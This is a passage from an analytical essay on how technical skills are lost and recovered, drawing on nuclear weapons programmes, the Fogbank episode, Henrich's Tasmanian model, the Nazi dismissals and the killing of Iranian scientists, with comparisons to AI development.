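Later programmes could buy equipment that the early ones had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of whether buying equipment removes the need for skill. Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a fairly large scientific workforce and good computers. The staff searched the published literature thoroughly, and the government bought advanced machinery from companies in several Western countries. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors examined the programme in unusual detail. Iraq had spent about fifteen years on it and still had no bomb. One assessment called the shortage of skilled staff Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel", because it held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

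Foreign governments also obstructed Iraq's programme. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that might have supplied plutonium, and Iraq had to turn to uranium enrichment, which most experts consider harder. Western governments intercepted some of the equipment. Machines and papers still did not make up for the missing people, but nobody can say how many of the fifteen years were due to lack of skill.

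Libya seems to have been further behind. Dennis writes that Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for making nuclear weapons, and that it is entirely unclear who in Libya could have used it.

Iran's enrichment programme shows how lacking a small piece of unwritten knowledge can delay a well-equipped project. Carrigan recounts that many of its centrifuges, which spin very fast, went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that the technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to cause the imbalance. They lost some machines and probably several weeks before learning this, but anyone could then pass the lesson on in a sentence, like the BLOOM team's discovery about number formats.

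### Why the second time is easier than the first

MacKenzie and Spinardi list several reasons not to exaggerate what losing skill would achieve. The broadest is Groves's point that later builders know a bomb can work. Before 1945, neither the German nor the Soviet government was convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on an American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research project into an all-out effort. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a medium-sized country could build a bomb, and China's 1964 test had a similar effect on poorer countries.

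Later programmes also knew which approaches had worked, so they could spend their money on one instead of several. This may have helped most later countries develop the hydrogen bomb faster. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. The sociologists think that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step. The later countries could also be confident that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and that confidence would remain even if the experts retired.

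Related industries also preserve some of the same skills. Engineers in nuclear power learn to handle and machine radioactive metals, and some military and mining engineers are expert in explosives. Carrigan argues that governments have relied heavily on such training. South Africa, for example, sent five future heads of its laboratories to the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly to learn about peaceful uses of nuclear energy. She found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Iran may be an exception, since Dennis reports that it apparently hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers. Closing every weapons laboratory would therefore leave much of the skill intact unless the related industries closed as well.

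Finally, all the well-documented programmes treated the first bomb as a step towards a modern arsenal and spared no effort to make sure that it worked. A government or terrorist group content with a crude device might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that such a group could succeed with ordinary equipment if it got hold of the nuclear material. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth, and Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed the need for people with practical experience. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi say only that they cannot rule it out.

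With these qualifications, MacKenzie and Spinardi reach a fairly modest conclusion. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a rebuilding programme and gives other countries time to notice it. Dennis likewise thinks a lack of skill would probably make a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early without stopping it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also say that uninventing the bomb would require nuclear material to be controlled and governments to stop wanting the weapons. So even the researchers who put the most emphasis on tacit knowledge do not expect its loss alone to end a capability.

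### A reply from Los Alamos

MacKenzie and Spinardi also worried that the United States might lose its skills by accident. It had stopped nuclear testing by 1995, and the designers who had learned from tests were retiring. Older staff said that during an earlier three-year pause, which began in 1958, people, especially the younger ones, came to trust their calculations too much. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the calculations had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

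In 2007 Benjamin Sims replied from Los Alamos that the two sociologists had taken too narrow a view of where the skill lies. He argued that many specialities besides design hold it, and that it changes form instead of vanishing when the work changes. Events had partly supported him, since the laboratories had survived the end of testing and intended to certify weapons without it. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes their staff learning new skills as they used modern physics to reinterpret test results filed away since the 1950s and 1960s, and rewrote old codes for new supercomputers.

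Sims's point about specialities seems right, and it fits the history of Los Alamos, where theorists were soon a small minority. It is harder to know whether the new skills are as good as the old ones, because designers can no longer find their mistakes by exploding bombs, as they did in the 1980s. Some skills did disappear. When the government needed more Fogbank, a material used in some warheads, the plant's staff no longer knew how to make it.

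His reply also applies only to organisations that still exist. Skills can change form at Los Alamos because the government pays thousands of people to keep working on the same weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a case where the government closed the laboratories and nobody did the work for two generations. Nobody would then be left to adapt the old skills.

### How far bomb-making resembles building AI

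The most obvious difference is the number of skilled people. A few dozen retirements could have removed most of America's bomb designers, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that frontier AI research involves at least thousands of people. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the fifty designers were only the most experienced members of organisations that employed thousands. Nobody has published a count of the people who have led the training of a frontier model, and that number may also be small.

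AI engineers seem to learn faster than bomb designers. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than six years later, so nobody who worked on GPT-4 could have had ten years of experience with transformers. If everyone who now trains frontier models disappeared, their successors would presumably need years to learn to do their work, but probably fewer than new bomb designers would.

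Secrecy kept bomb-making skills within a few government laboratories. This slowed other countries down, but it also made the skills easier to lose, because nobody outside could keep them in use. AI was developed in the open, and because engineers publish and change jobs, several companies in at least two countries now have similar skills. If the leading developers keep becoming more secretive, the newest skills will be concentrated in fewer places, somewhat as they were at Los Alamos, though Fuchs's career shows that even wartime secrecy could fail.

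Practice is also much cheaper in AI. Nuclear tests were so expensive and politically sensitive that designers could never test a warhead as thoroughly as they wanted, and a country starting a weapons programme might work for years before its first test. Karpathy's rebuild of GPT-2 cost $73, and a beginner can make hundreds of mistakes on even smaller models in a month and see the result of each. This advantage shrinks near the frontier, where a single run can cost millions of dollars. Engineers there must decide which small-model results to trust, much as bomb designers must decide whether to trust a simulation code.

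More of the work in AI than in bomb design is already code. A training program makes the model itself, whereas a bomb designer's program only predicts what a weapon will do, and machinists and other skilled workers still have to make it. Once an engineer has fixed a problem in a training program, everyone who downloads the new version benefits without needing to understand the fix. Dennis describes the same process in biology. When researchers began copying DNA with a method called PCR, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but later laboratories could buy a machine. In AI, an engineer can turn a personal skill into a shared tool in an afternoon.

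The people in AI most like the machinists work in chip factories. Making advanced chips is a physical craft, like making warheads, and few companies can do it. A society that lost its model-builders but kept its chips could start practising again at once. If it lost the chips and the factories, rebuilding could take the decade or more that Scher and colleagues describe, however many machine learning engineers were still alive.

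## How working skills have been lost

When the US government needed more Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, American workers no longer knew how to make it. This is one of the best-documented cases of a modern industrial skill being lost. Fogbank is used in the W76, a warhead for American and British submarine missiles. The government keeps its composition secret, but outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, placed between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989, when the last W76 was complete, and workers later dismantled the production line.

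### How Fogbank went missing and came back

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed Fogbank again. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

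The agency recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. It did none of this properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. It was also the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in thirty years, so its builders were out of practice too. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money was needed for other weapons, and resumed only in 2004.

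The agency dropped the substitute almost immediately. It could not show with its computer models that another material would work as well, and the Navy preferred one that had been through nuclear tests. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. But in its own review of an earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead, the agency called the assumption that "we did it before so we can do it again" often wrong.

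In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but it still missed its deadline. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. About $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited. Some retellings, including the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, add the $23 million to the $69 million, which counts the substitute twice.

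The new Fogbank did not work at first because it was too pure. According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, cited by TWZ, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant to modern standards. The new process removed more of an impurity than the old one had, and the material needed that impurity to work. The agency then changed the process to keep it in.

Nobody seems to have known in the 1980s that the impurity mattered, so more careful records would probably have left it out, and a retired worker might not have thought to mention it. The original factory got the right result partly by luck. After solving the problem, the new staff understood this part of the process better than its inventors had.

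### Lost knowledge or bad management

Ralph Vartabedian of the Los Angeles Times wrote in May 2009 that the delay appeared to confirm old worries that technical expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), a blog post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued instead that the GAO had found terrible management, not missing expertise.

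The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank, but said that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the restart. It added that the new Fogbank was as good as the old, "if not better". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's official answers in full.

All of them had a stake in the answer. The agency was defending its competence, and people who wanted new warhead designs could cite lost skills as proof that the old warheads would not last. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group NukeWatch, draws the opposite lesson, that restoring production only required giving it some priority.

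The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The new plant opened around spring 2006, and the agency later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process took about two years, which is what the planners had allowed. If the plant had opened on time, the first warhead would probably have been close to schedule, so management explains most of the delay. But an organisation that still had experienced staff and a working plant would not have needed those two years, or at least not all of them.

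Fogbank also shows that an industrial skill can disappear in about a decade, much faster than the couple of generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind for bomb design. This skill was unusually easy to lose because it seems to have existed at one site, with one customer, and secrecy kept outsiders from learning it. Once the customer stopped ordering, nobody had a reason to practise. The people who recovered it still had some records, the pilot plant and help from the weapons laboratories, so the case shows how long recovery takes under fairly good conditions.

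The agency had similar trouble with the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic the agency no longer made. It spent $11 million trying to develop a replacement, but the new material would not hold its shape. The programme met its deadline only because the military relaxed a requirement from the 1960s and cut the number of bombs, and the agency could reuse the old plastic from other B61s it was dismantling. A group that had forgotten how to train a large model could likewise use saved weights, which, unlike the plastic, would not run out.

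People can also replace a lost technology with a different one that does the same job. In the 2009 Washington Examiner essay on whether the United States could still build a Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, an aerospace consultant says that much of the original work was "more art than science". NASA instead designed a different rocket, which sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in 2022. Someone rebuilding AI would likewise need a system that could do the same work as GPT-4, not an exact copy of it. Counting every vanished skill would therefore exaggerate how much a society can no longer do.

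### How a whole population might lose a skill

Fogbank's makers stopped working. More surprisingly, people might lose a skill even while they continue to practise and teach it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

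The clearest evidence of loss comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site in Tasmania, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Archaeologists think people had used some of them to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians in the eighteenth century also lacked. Stone tools slowly improved over the same period, so the loss did not affect all skills equally.

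Henrich explains this with a model of learning that assumes people everywhere are equally clever. In the model, N people learn a skill, such as making nets, and a number represents each person's ability. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best practitioner. Most do worse, and the most common result is lower than the best practitioner's ability by an amount α. But results vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a lucky mistake or experiment occasionally makes a learner better than the person they copied.

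The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average of this curve is 0.577β above its most common value, so the average learner falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577β. The teacher, as the best of N people, can be expected to be better than the old average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the teacher's lead minus the learners' shortfall:

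change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population helps because its best member is likely to be better. More varied mistakes also help, since learners can copy the good ones and ignore the bad. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep the skill from declining:

N* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>.

If α is seven times β, N* is about 616 learners. Each increase of one in the ratio of α to β multiplies N* by about 2.7, so a ratio of eight requires about 1,674 learners and a ratio of nine about 4,550.

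Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 1,000 learners for a typical skill, or 800 without older people. As an illustration, he considers a drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000. A skill with a ratio of seven would keep improving after the drop, but more slowly. A skill with a ratio of eight would decline until people were left with a simpler version that was easier to copy. This fits the finding that stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. But nobody had measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so the model shows only that a smaller population could have had this effect.

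Other islands may have had similar losses. Henrich cites a 1912 paper by W. H. R. Rivers, who reported that people in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, had lost the ability to make seaworthy canoes and were using crude bamboo rafts. People in the nearby Banks Islands had gone without canoes for a time, then gradually started building them again, though less well than before. Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence is too thin to support any particular model.

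### Testing the model with groups of volunteers

In the laboratory, experimenters can vary the size of a group and hold everything else constant, which archaeologists cannot do. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched a demonstration of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over many rounds and could learn from one another's results. Larger groups forgot less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to retain both skills.

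The following year Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues passed skills along chains of ten laboratory "generations", in which each learner could study the work of either one or five people from the generation before. Learners with five teachers got steadily better at using an image editor from one generation to the next, while those with one teacher did not improve. In a second experiment, trained experts taught the first learners to tie difficult knots. The skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher, which is the kind of loss Henrich proposed for Tasmania.

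But an experiment that Nicolas Fay and colleagues published in 2019 had the opposite result. They had 543 people make paper aeroplanes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, as Henrich's model predicts, yet the planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw a single plane. The researchers suspected that several planes were too many to remember and compare. In Henrich's model, learners always identify the best practitioner and copy only that person, which real learners apparently sometimes fail to do.

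The experiments therefore support the model in cases where people can tell whose work is best and learn from it. But they last a few hours and involve a handful of people, so they cannot show whether a population of hundreds would lose a craft over thousands of years.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Some archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians lost as much as Henrich thinks. He describes fishing as perhaps their most striking loss. Fish bones are common at sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and absent after about 3,800 years ago. Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that people went on leaving seal bones long after the fish bones stopped. He adds that his argument does not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if people on a cold island had never learned to fish. But if they had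 never learned, their lack of fishing would not be an example of a lost skill.

Others think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble. One archaeologist argued that grease and ochre on the skin protected people from the weather better than clothes did, and several have argued that seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived further from the equator in a similar maritime climate and hunted similar animals. They fished with nets, lines and barbed spears, wore sewn skins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. There were also at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

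This makes it hard to believe that climate alone explains the Tasmanians' simple tools. But two places can differ in many ways besides population, and a survey of 23 hunter-gatherer societies that Henrich also uses suggests that environment matters. On average, Arctic peoples had the most complex equipment for getting food, while desert and tropical peoples had simpler equipment than those in temperate places. The Tasmanians were still unusual, since the temperate group with the next simplest equipment scored more than twice as high for complexity. The Tasmanians tied for last place overall with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland.

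Chance might also explain some losses. If only a few people in a small population can make something, they may all die before teaching it. Henrich accepts that this can happen but thinks such deaths would remove simple and complex skills alike, and that somebody would probably reinvent a useful tool within a few thousand years. In his model, people might reinvent it repeatedly, but the skill would fade again each time because there would be too few skilled people to learn from.

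Later critics argue that the model links population to complexity only under implausible conditions, and that surveys of hunter-gatherers often find no such link. Henrich had tested two of his assumptions in the original paper. Replacing the Gumbel curve with a more symmetrical one left the pattern much the same. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time and otherwise learn from their parents, skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same. His N is the number of people who learn from one another, not a census count, so a small band that often meets its neighbours belongs to a larger pool.

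That last point may explain why some surveys find no link. It also makes the theory harder to test, because anyone who finds a small population with elaborate tools can say it must have had more contact with outsiders. Tasmania is safer to use as an illustration of how skills might fade than as proof that they do.

### What writing and code change

Net-makers in Henrich's model learn only from living people. If the best one dies without a good student, everyone afterwards starts from a lower level. Writing lets people learn from someone who died long ago. With code, they don't even need to fully understand the instructions, because a computer can carry them out.

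Henrich notes that α and β are both zero when copying is perfect. The formula then gives no change, whatever the population size. A training program, a data set or a file of weights will be the same after a thousand copies, and one careful owner can preserve it as well as a million. Population size still affects whether anybody improves the program, but explicit knowledge has no minimum number of holders below which it gets worse.

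People can still become less able to use the file. Desmond (2016) retold the warhead story in *Chasing Fogbank*, written for a Microsoft magazine for software developers. Developers face a similar problem because companies often depend on old programs that still run but that nobody on the staff understands well enough to change. Reading a training program and working out why it failed take largely tacit knowledge, so Henrich's model could apply to these skills.

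An old program may also have depended on something its engineers didn't know mattered, as Fogbank depended on an impurity. Their good results might have come partly from a default setting in somebody else's library, or from the way a particular chip rounds numbers. A later team could get worse results from the same code with newer chips and cleaner data, and find no explanation in the records. ByteDance's team had a similar problem when its first attempt to follow DeepSeek's published method fell short, although DeepSeek may have known about the missing details and left them out.

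However, AI engineers can find such problems more easily than the Fogbank team could, because experiments on small models are quick and cheap. In Henrich's model, if a skill is simple enough, learners may improve so much through their own experience that the typical learner ends up better than the teacher. α is then negative, and average skill rises even in a tiny population. Henrich thinks this is rare for traditional crafts, but it probably describes training a small network, where a beginner with a textbook and a laptop gets constant feedback.

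Frontier training is closer to the crafts he had in mind, because practice is expensive and newcomers depend more on experienced colleagues. Nobody has measured α or β for this work. Anyone who did would also have to decide whom to count in N, because most of these engineers can learn freely only from people at their own company.

Secrecy could therefore make frontier skills more fragile even if the total number of engineers stays the same. Suppose 4,000 people learn a skill with a ratio of eight. If they can all learn from the best of them, average skill rises by about 0.87β in each generation. If they work in four companies of 1,000 that share nothing, average skill falls by about 0.52β. Real companies are less isolated because they publish some of their methods and engineers change jobs, but a developer that published nothing and never lost staff to a rival would be more like isolated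 Tasmania than its size suggests.

A long ban on large training runs would also put the skill of running them at risk, because nobody would be practising it at full scale. Most of the workers who knew how to make Fogbank had gone after eleven years without production, and a ban of that length might have a similar effect on engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working on one model. The loss would be smaller if the ban allowed engineers to go on training small models, since much of the work is the same. They could also write down what they knew before the ban began, which few of the Fogbank workers at Y-12 seem to have done. Their successors would still have to learn the rest by making mistakes on large training runs, which would require thousands of chips.

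## What happened when experts were killed, expelled or scattered

The Fogbank workers retired, and Tasmania's toolmakers lost their skills over thousands of years. Governments have also removed experts suddenly and on purpose, often leaving the books and papers in place. These cases are closer to the scenario in the argument about AI, and an economist has measured the damage in one of them.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

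On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, Germany's Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 1,111 people, about 15% of their researchers. About ten years later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two disasters to compare what scientists and buildings contribute to research. This is normally hard because good scientists tend to join well-equipped departments, and success helps a department attract people and money. But the Nazis dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, regardless of the state of their laboratories, and the bombers did not single out physics departments. The two losses also fell on different places. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians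 but suffered little from bombing, while some departments lost nobody because they had employed no Jewish or politically suspect mathematicians. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that had lost many scientists with those that had lost few, and do the same for bomb damage.

Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, a noticeable but limited drop. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. In Waldinger's data, which go up to 1980, the bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in the long run.

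If the effect grew in proportion to the loss, a department that lost half its scientists would have fallen behind by a full standard deviation. This is an extrapolation, and the harm also depended on who left. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than average, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that lost one found it harder to hire well, and the weaker people it hired presumably made the next appointment harder too. Losing a building doesn't have this effect, because a university with enough money can replace a laboratory whether or not it was famous.

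More surprisingly, the scientists who kept their jobs seem to have worked as well as before. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing good colleagues in their own department made the remaining scientists less productive. They could presumably get what they needed from journals and from colleagues elsewhere.

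Their students fared worse. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, in some cases into the 1980s. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. When quality was one standard deviation lower, a student was 13 percentage points less likely to publish the thesis in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become a full professor. The student's work also received 6.3 fewer lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11.

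The two results fit the earlier distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, since a trained mathematician can keep up by reading but a beginner needs someone to learn from. But some of the students' losses may have had nothing to do with skill. Eminent professors also recommend students and introduce them to potential employers, and a good student without that help could easily miss out on a professorship.

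Waldinger compared German departments with one another, so his figures don't measure the loss to German science as a whole. They leave out anything that hurt all departments equally, such as the country's isolation during the war. They could also exaggerate the national loss, because if a gifted young physicist avoided a damaged department and joined an undamaged one, the gap between the two grew although Germany had lost nobody. His main measure was new research. About 85% of the researchers kept their posts in the first wave of dismissals, and nothing in these studies suggests that Germany forgot any mathematics or chemistry it had known in 1932.

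### Where the expelled chemists went

When a dismissed professor emigrated, the German department lost about as much as if the professor had died, but the professor's knowledge was far more likely to survive. The great majority of dismissed mathematicians left Germany almost immediately, and most of the few who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Aid organisations in Britain and the United States helped the emigrants find work, though the most famous often didn't need the help.

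*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports that German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers between 1933 and 1941, and that more than 80 of the 93 found professional work abroad. Britain and the United States took 26 each, and the rest went to about a dozen countries, including Turkey and Palestine.

To test whether the émigré chemists had brought their knowledge with them, Moser and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970. They compared 60 technical fields in which German academic chemists who moved to the United States had held American patents with 106 fields in which only other German academic chemists had. After 1933, patenting by Americans rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields. It was still higher there in the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish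 Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary from NBER, the American economic research organisation that circulated the paper.

Moser and colleagues ran a second test in case the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. It used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with a career in America in mind, and it gave a larger increase, of 71%. The weakest point is that some fields may already have been growing faster before the chemists arrived. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each field's earlier trend, their estimates shrank more than under any other check they made.

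The increase came mainly from new people entering the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Americans who had patented jointly with an émigré became especially active in these fields after 1940. The people who patented with those Americans also became much more active there after 1933, and they stayed more productive through the 1960s. In effect, the émigré chemists taught other people, who held much of their knowledge within a couple of decades.

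The dismissals also helped Germany's enemies. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe were among the émigrés who worked on the American atomic bomb. The German chemists, however, faced visa delays and anti-Semitic employers. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. A government that expelled its AI engineers would also risk helping its enemies, and the risk would probably be greater because companies in other countries already do the same work and could hire the engineers within weeks.

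### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Killing experts prevents them from moving abroad. In the early hours of 13 June 2025, at the start of a twelve-day war, Israel killed nine Iranian nuclear scientists, most of them at home. Their knowledge was an explicit target, since the Israeli military called them "knowledge centers" of a weapons programme, according to JNS's *Israeli strikes slay nine senior Iranian nuclear experts* (2025). Iran denies that it ever sought nuclear weapons.

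Counts of the dead vary. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that there were at least 14, a figure repeated in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The most carefully documented count is in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, published in July 2025 by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. It identified 19 people, 11 from a list issued by the Israeli military and eight from Iranian media. Some of the eight may not have been targets. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an AI expert who may have died because a neighbouring building exploded. Eleven is therefore the safest figure for nuclear scientists Israel meant to kill in that war, and 19 is the most inclusive.

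The total has grown since. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that many key scientists involved in suspected weapons work had died in 2025 and 2026. Nobody seems to have published a list for 2026 as detailed as the institute's.

The eleven had an average age of 60. At least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, a secret weapons programme that officially ended in 2003 or 2004. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, four in the device that supplies the first neutrons, and at least three in computer simulation. Ten had held university posts, where they could teach the next generation and find recruits.

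Iran's nuclear weapons programme had prepared for losing people, though probably not for having them killed. In the late summer of 2003, the leaders of the programme, known as the Amad Plan, met to decide how to shrink and hide it without giving up the ability to build a bomb. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi wanted the staff to document all their work so far. Masoud Alimohammadi agreed, and added that they should not lose their good people. Assassins killed Alimohammadi in 2010, and Israel killed Tehranchi in 2025. Israel had also stolen a large part of the programme's archive in 2018, and in 2025 it destroyed a copy in the basement of a headquarters in Tehran. It is not publicly known whether other copies exist.

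### Whether the knowledge survived

Zarka said the deaths had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", but Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades, as Millennium Post reported. An analyst quoted by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, thought that blueprints would survive and that a new generation of doctoral students would eventually work out the rest. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise held that Iran could replace the scientists over time. But it also took seriously an Israeli estimate, reportedly shared by the head of the CIA, that Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons had been set back "many years".

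These opinions are compatible, because a country can lose years of progress and still recover. The Institute for Science and International Security made a stronger claim, objecting to the phrase "knowledge cannot be destroyed" because people can forget, lose or suppress knowledge. It argued that in such a secretive programme, probably only a few people understood the latest work and how the parts were meant to fit together. This is plausible, and secrecy creates the same weakness for frontier AI developers. But the institute inferred this from how secret programmes usually work, and outsiders don't know what the eleven had told their deputies.

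One Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, but the president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five, said more candidly that the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. According to NDTV's *Dead Men Walking*, each key figure in the programme had a deputy in case of an attack. It also reports that Iran moved about 15 surviving researchers into hiding and replaced nuclear experts who taught at universities with people unconnected to the programme. NDTV counted only six dead scientists, well below the other figures, so its details need some caution. If they are right, hiding the experts protected their knowledge but kept them away from students, the group that suffered most in Waldinger's study.

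Fear may matter as much as the deaths. During the war Israel threatened a much larger group of scientists over social media and offered rewards to informers. Lamson thinks successors may be less willing to take part if they expect to be targets. Refusals would hold back the bomb programme without removing the knowledge, and scientists could resume work as soon as they felt safe. Some survivors might take their skills elsewhere. Fox News reported a worry that Iranian expertise in uranium could reach the black market.

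Six scientists linked to Iran's weapons programme were killed before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012. By June 2025 Iran had nevertheless accumulated more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*. The killings therefore did not stop the nuclear industry as a whole. This is weaker evidence about bomb design, because most of the dead had worked on weapons, and designing a weapon takes different skills from enriching uranium.

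The same distinction applies to the most quoted remark from the 2026 war. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told CBS nearly three weeks into the fighting that the Iranians "have the knowledge" and the industrial ability. He had just discussed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, so he may not have meant bomb design.

By late 2026 nobody outside Iran could say how far its nuclear programme had recovered. Grossi told the IAEA's board in September that inspectors had been unable to verify it for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that he had seen no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild the damaged sites. Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reported that Iran's delegation insisted at the September board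 meeting that no amount of force could destroy those capabilities. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in making further attacks look pointless.

Even if Iran never rebuilds, it will be hard to say why. Waldinger could separate the effect of losing people from the effect of losing buildings because he had many departments to compare, and the two losses fell unevenly across them. In Iran both losses hit one programme within twelve days, and Israel also made threats and destroyed records. If no rebuilding is visible, too few experts may remain, but the government may equally have decided to wait or be working somewhere the inspectors cannot see.

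### Removal across a whole society

Germany dismissed about one university researcher in seven, and Israel killed perhaps twenty people. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, went much further. It emptied the cities, closed nearly all the schools, and killed many people because they were educated. Hunger and disease killed many more, and other educated Cambodians escaped abroad. Historians usually estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people died, out of a population of about 8 million.

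After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power, the new government began reopening schools within months, though many of the teachers had little schooling themselves. Vietnam, the Soviet Union and their allies sent advisers and trained Cambodian students, and some refugees later came home with skills they had kept or acquired abroad. Cambodia had lost most of its doctors and engineers, and it recovered medicine and engineering largely because other countries still had people who could teach them.

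Cambodia is poor evidence about how much the loss of experts mattered, because the regime also wrecked hospitals, abolished money and broke up families, and civil war continued through the 1980s. The country would have recovered slowly even if all its doctors had survived.

### Why none of these cases tests a worldwide removal

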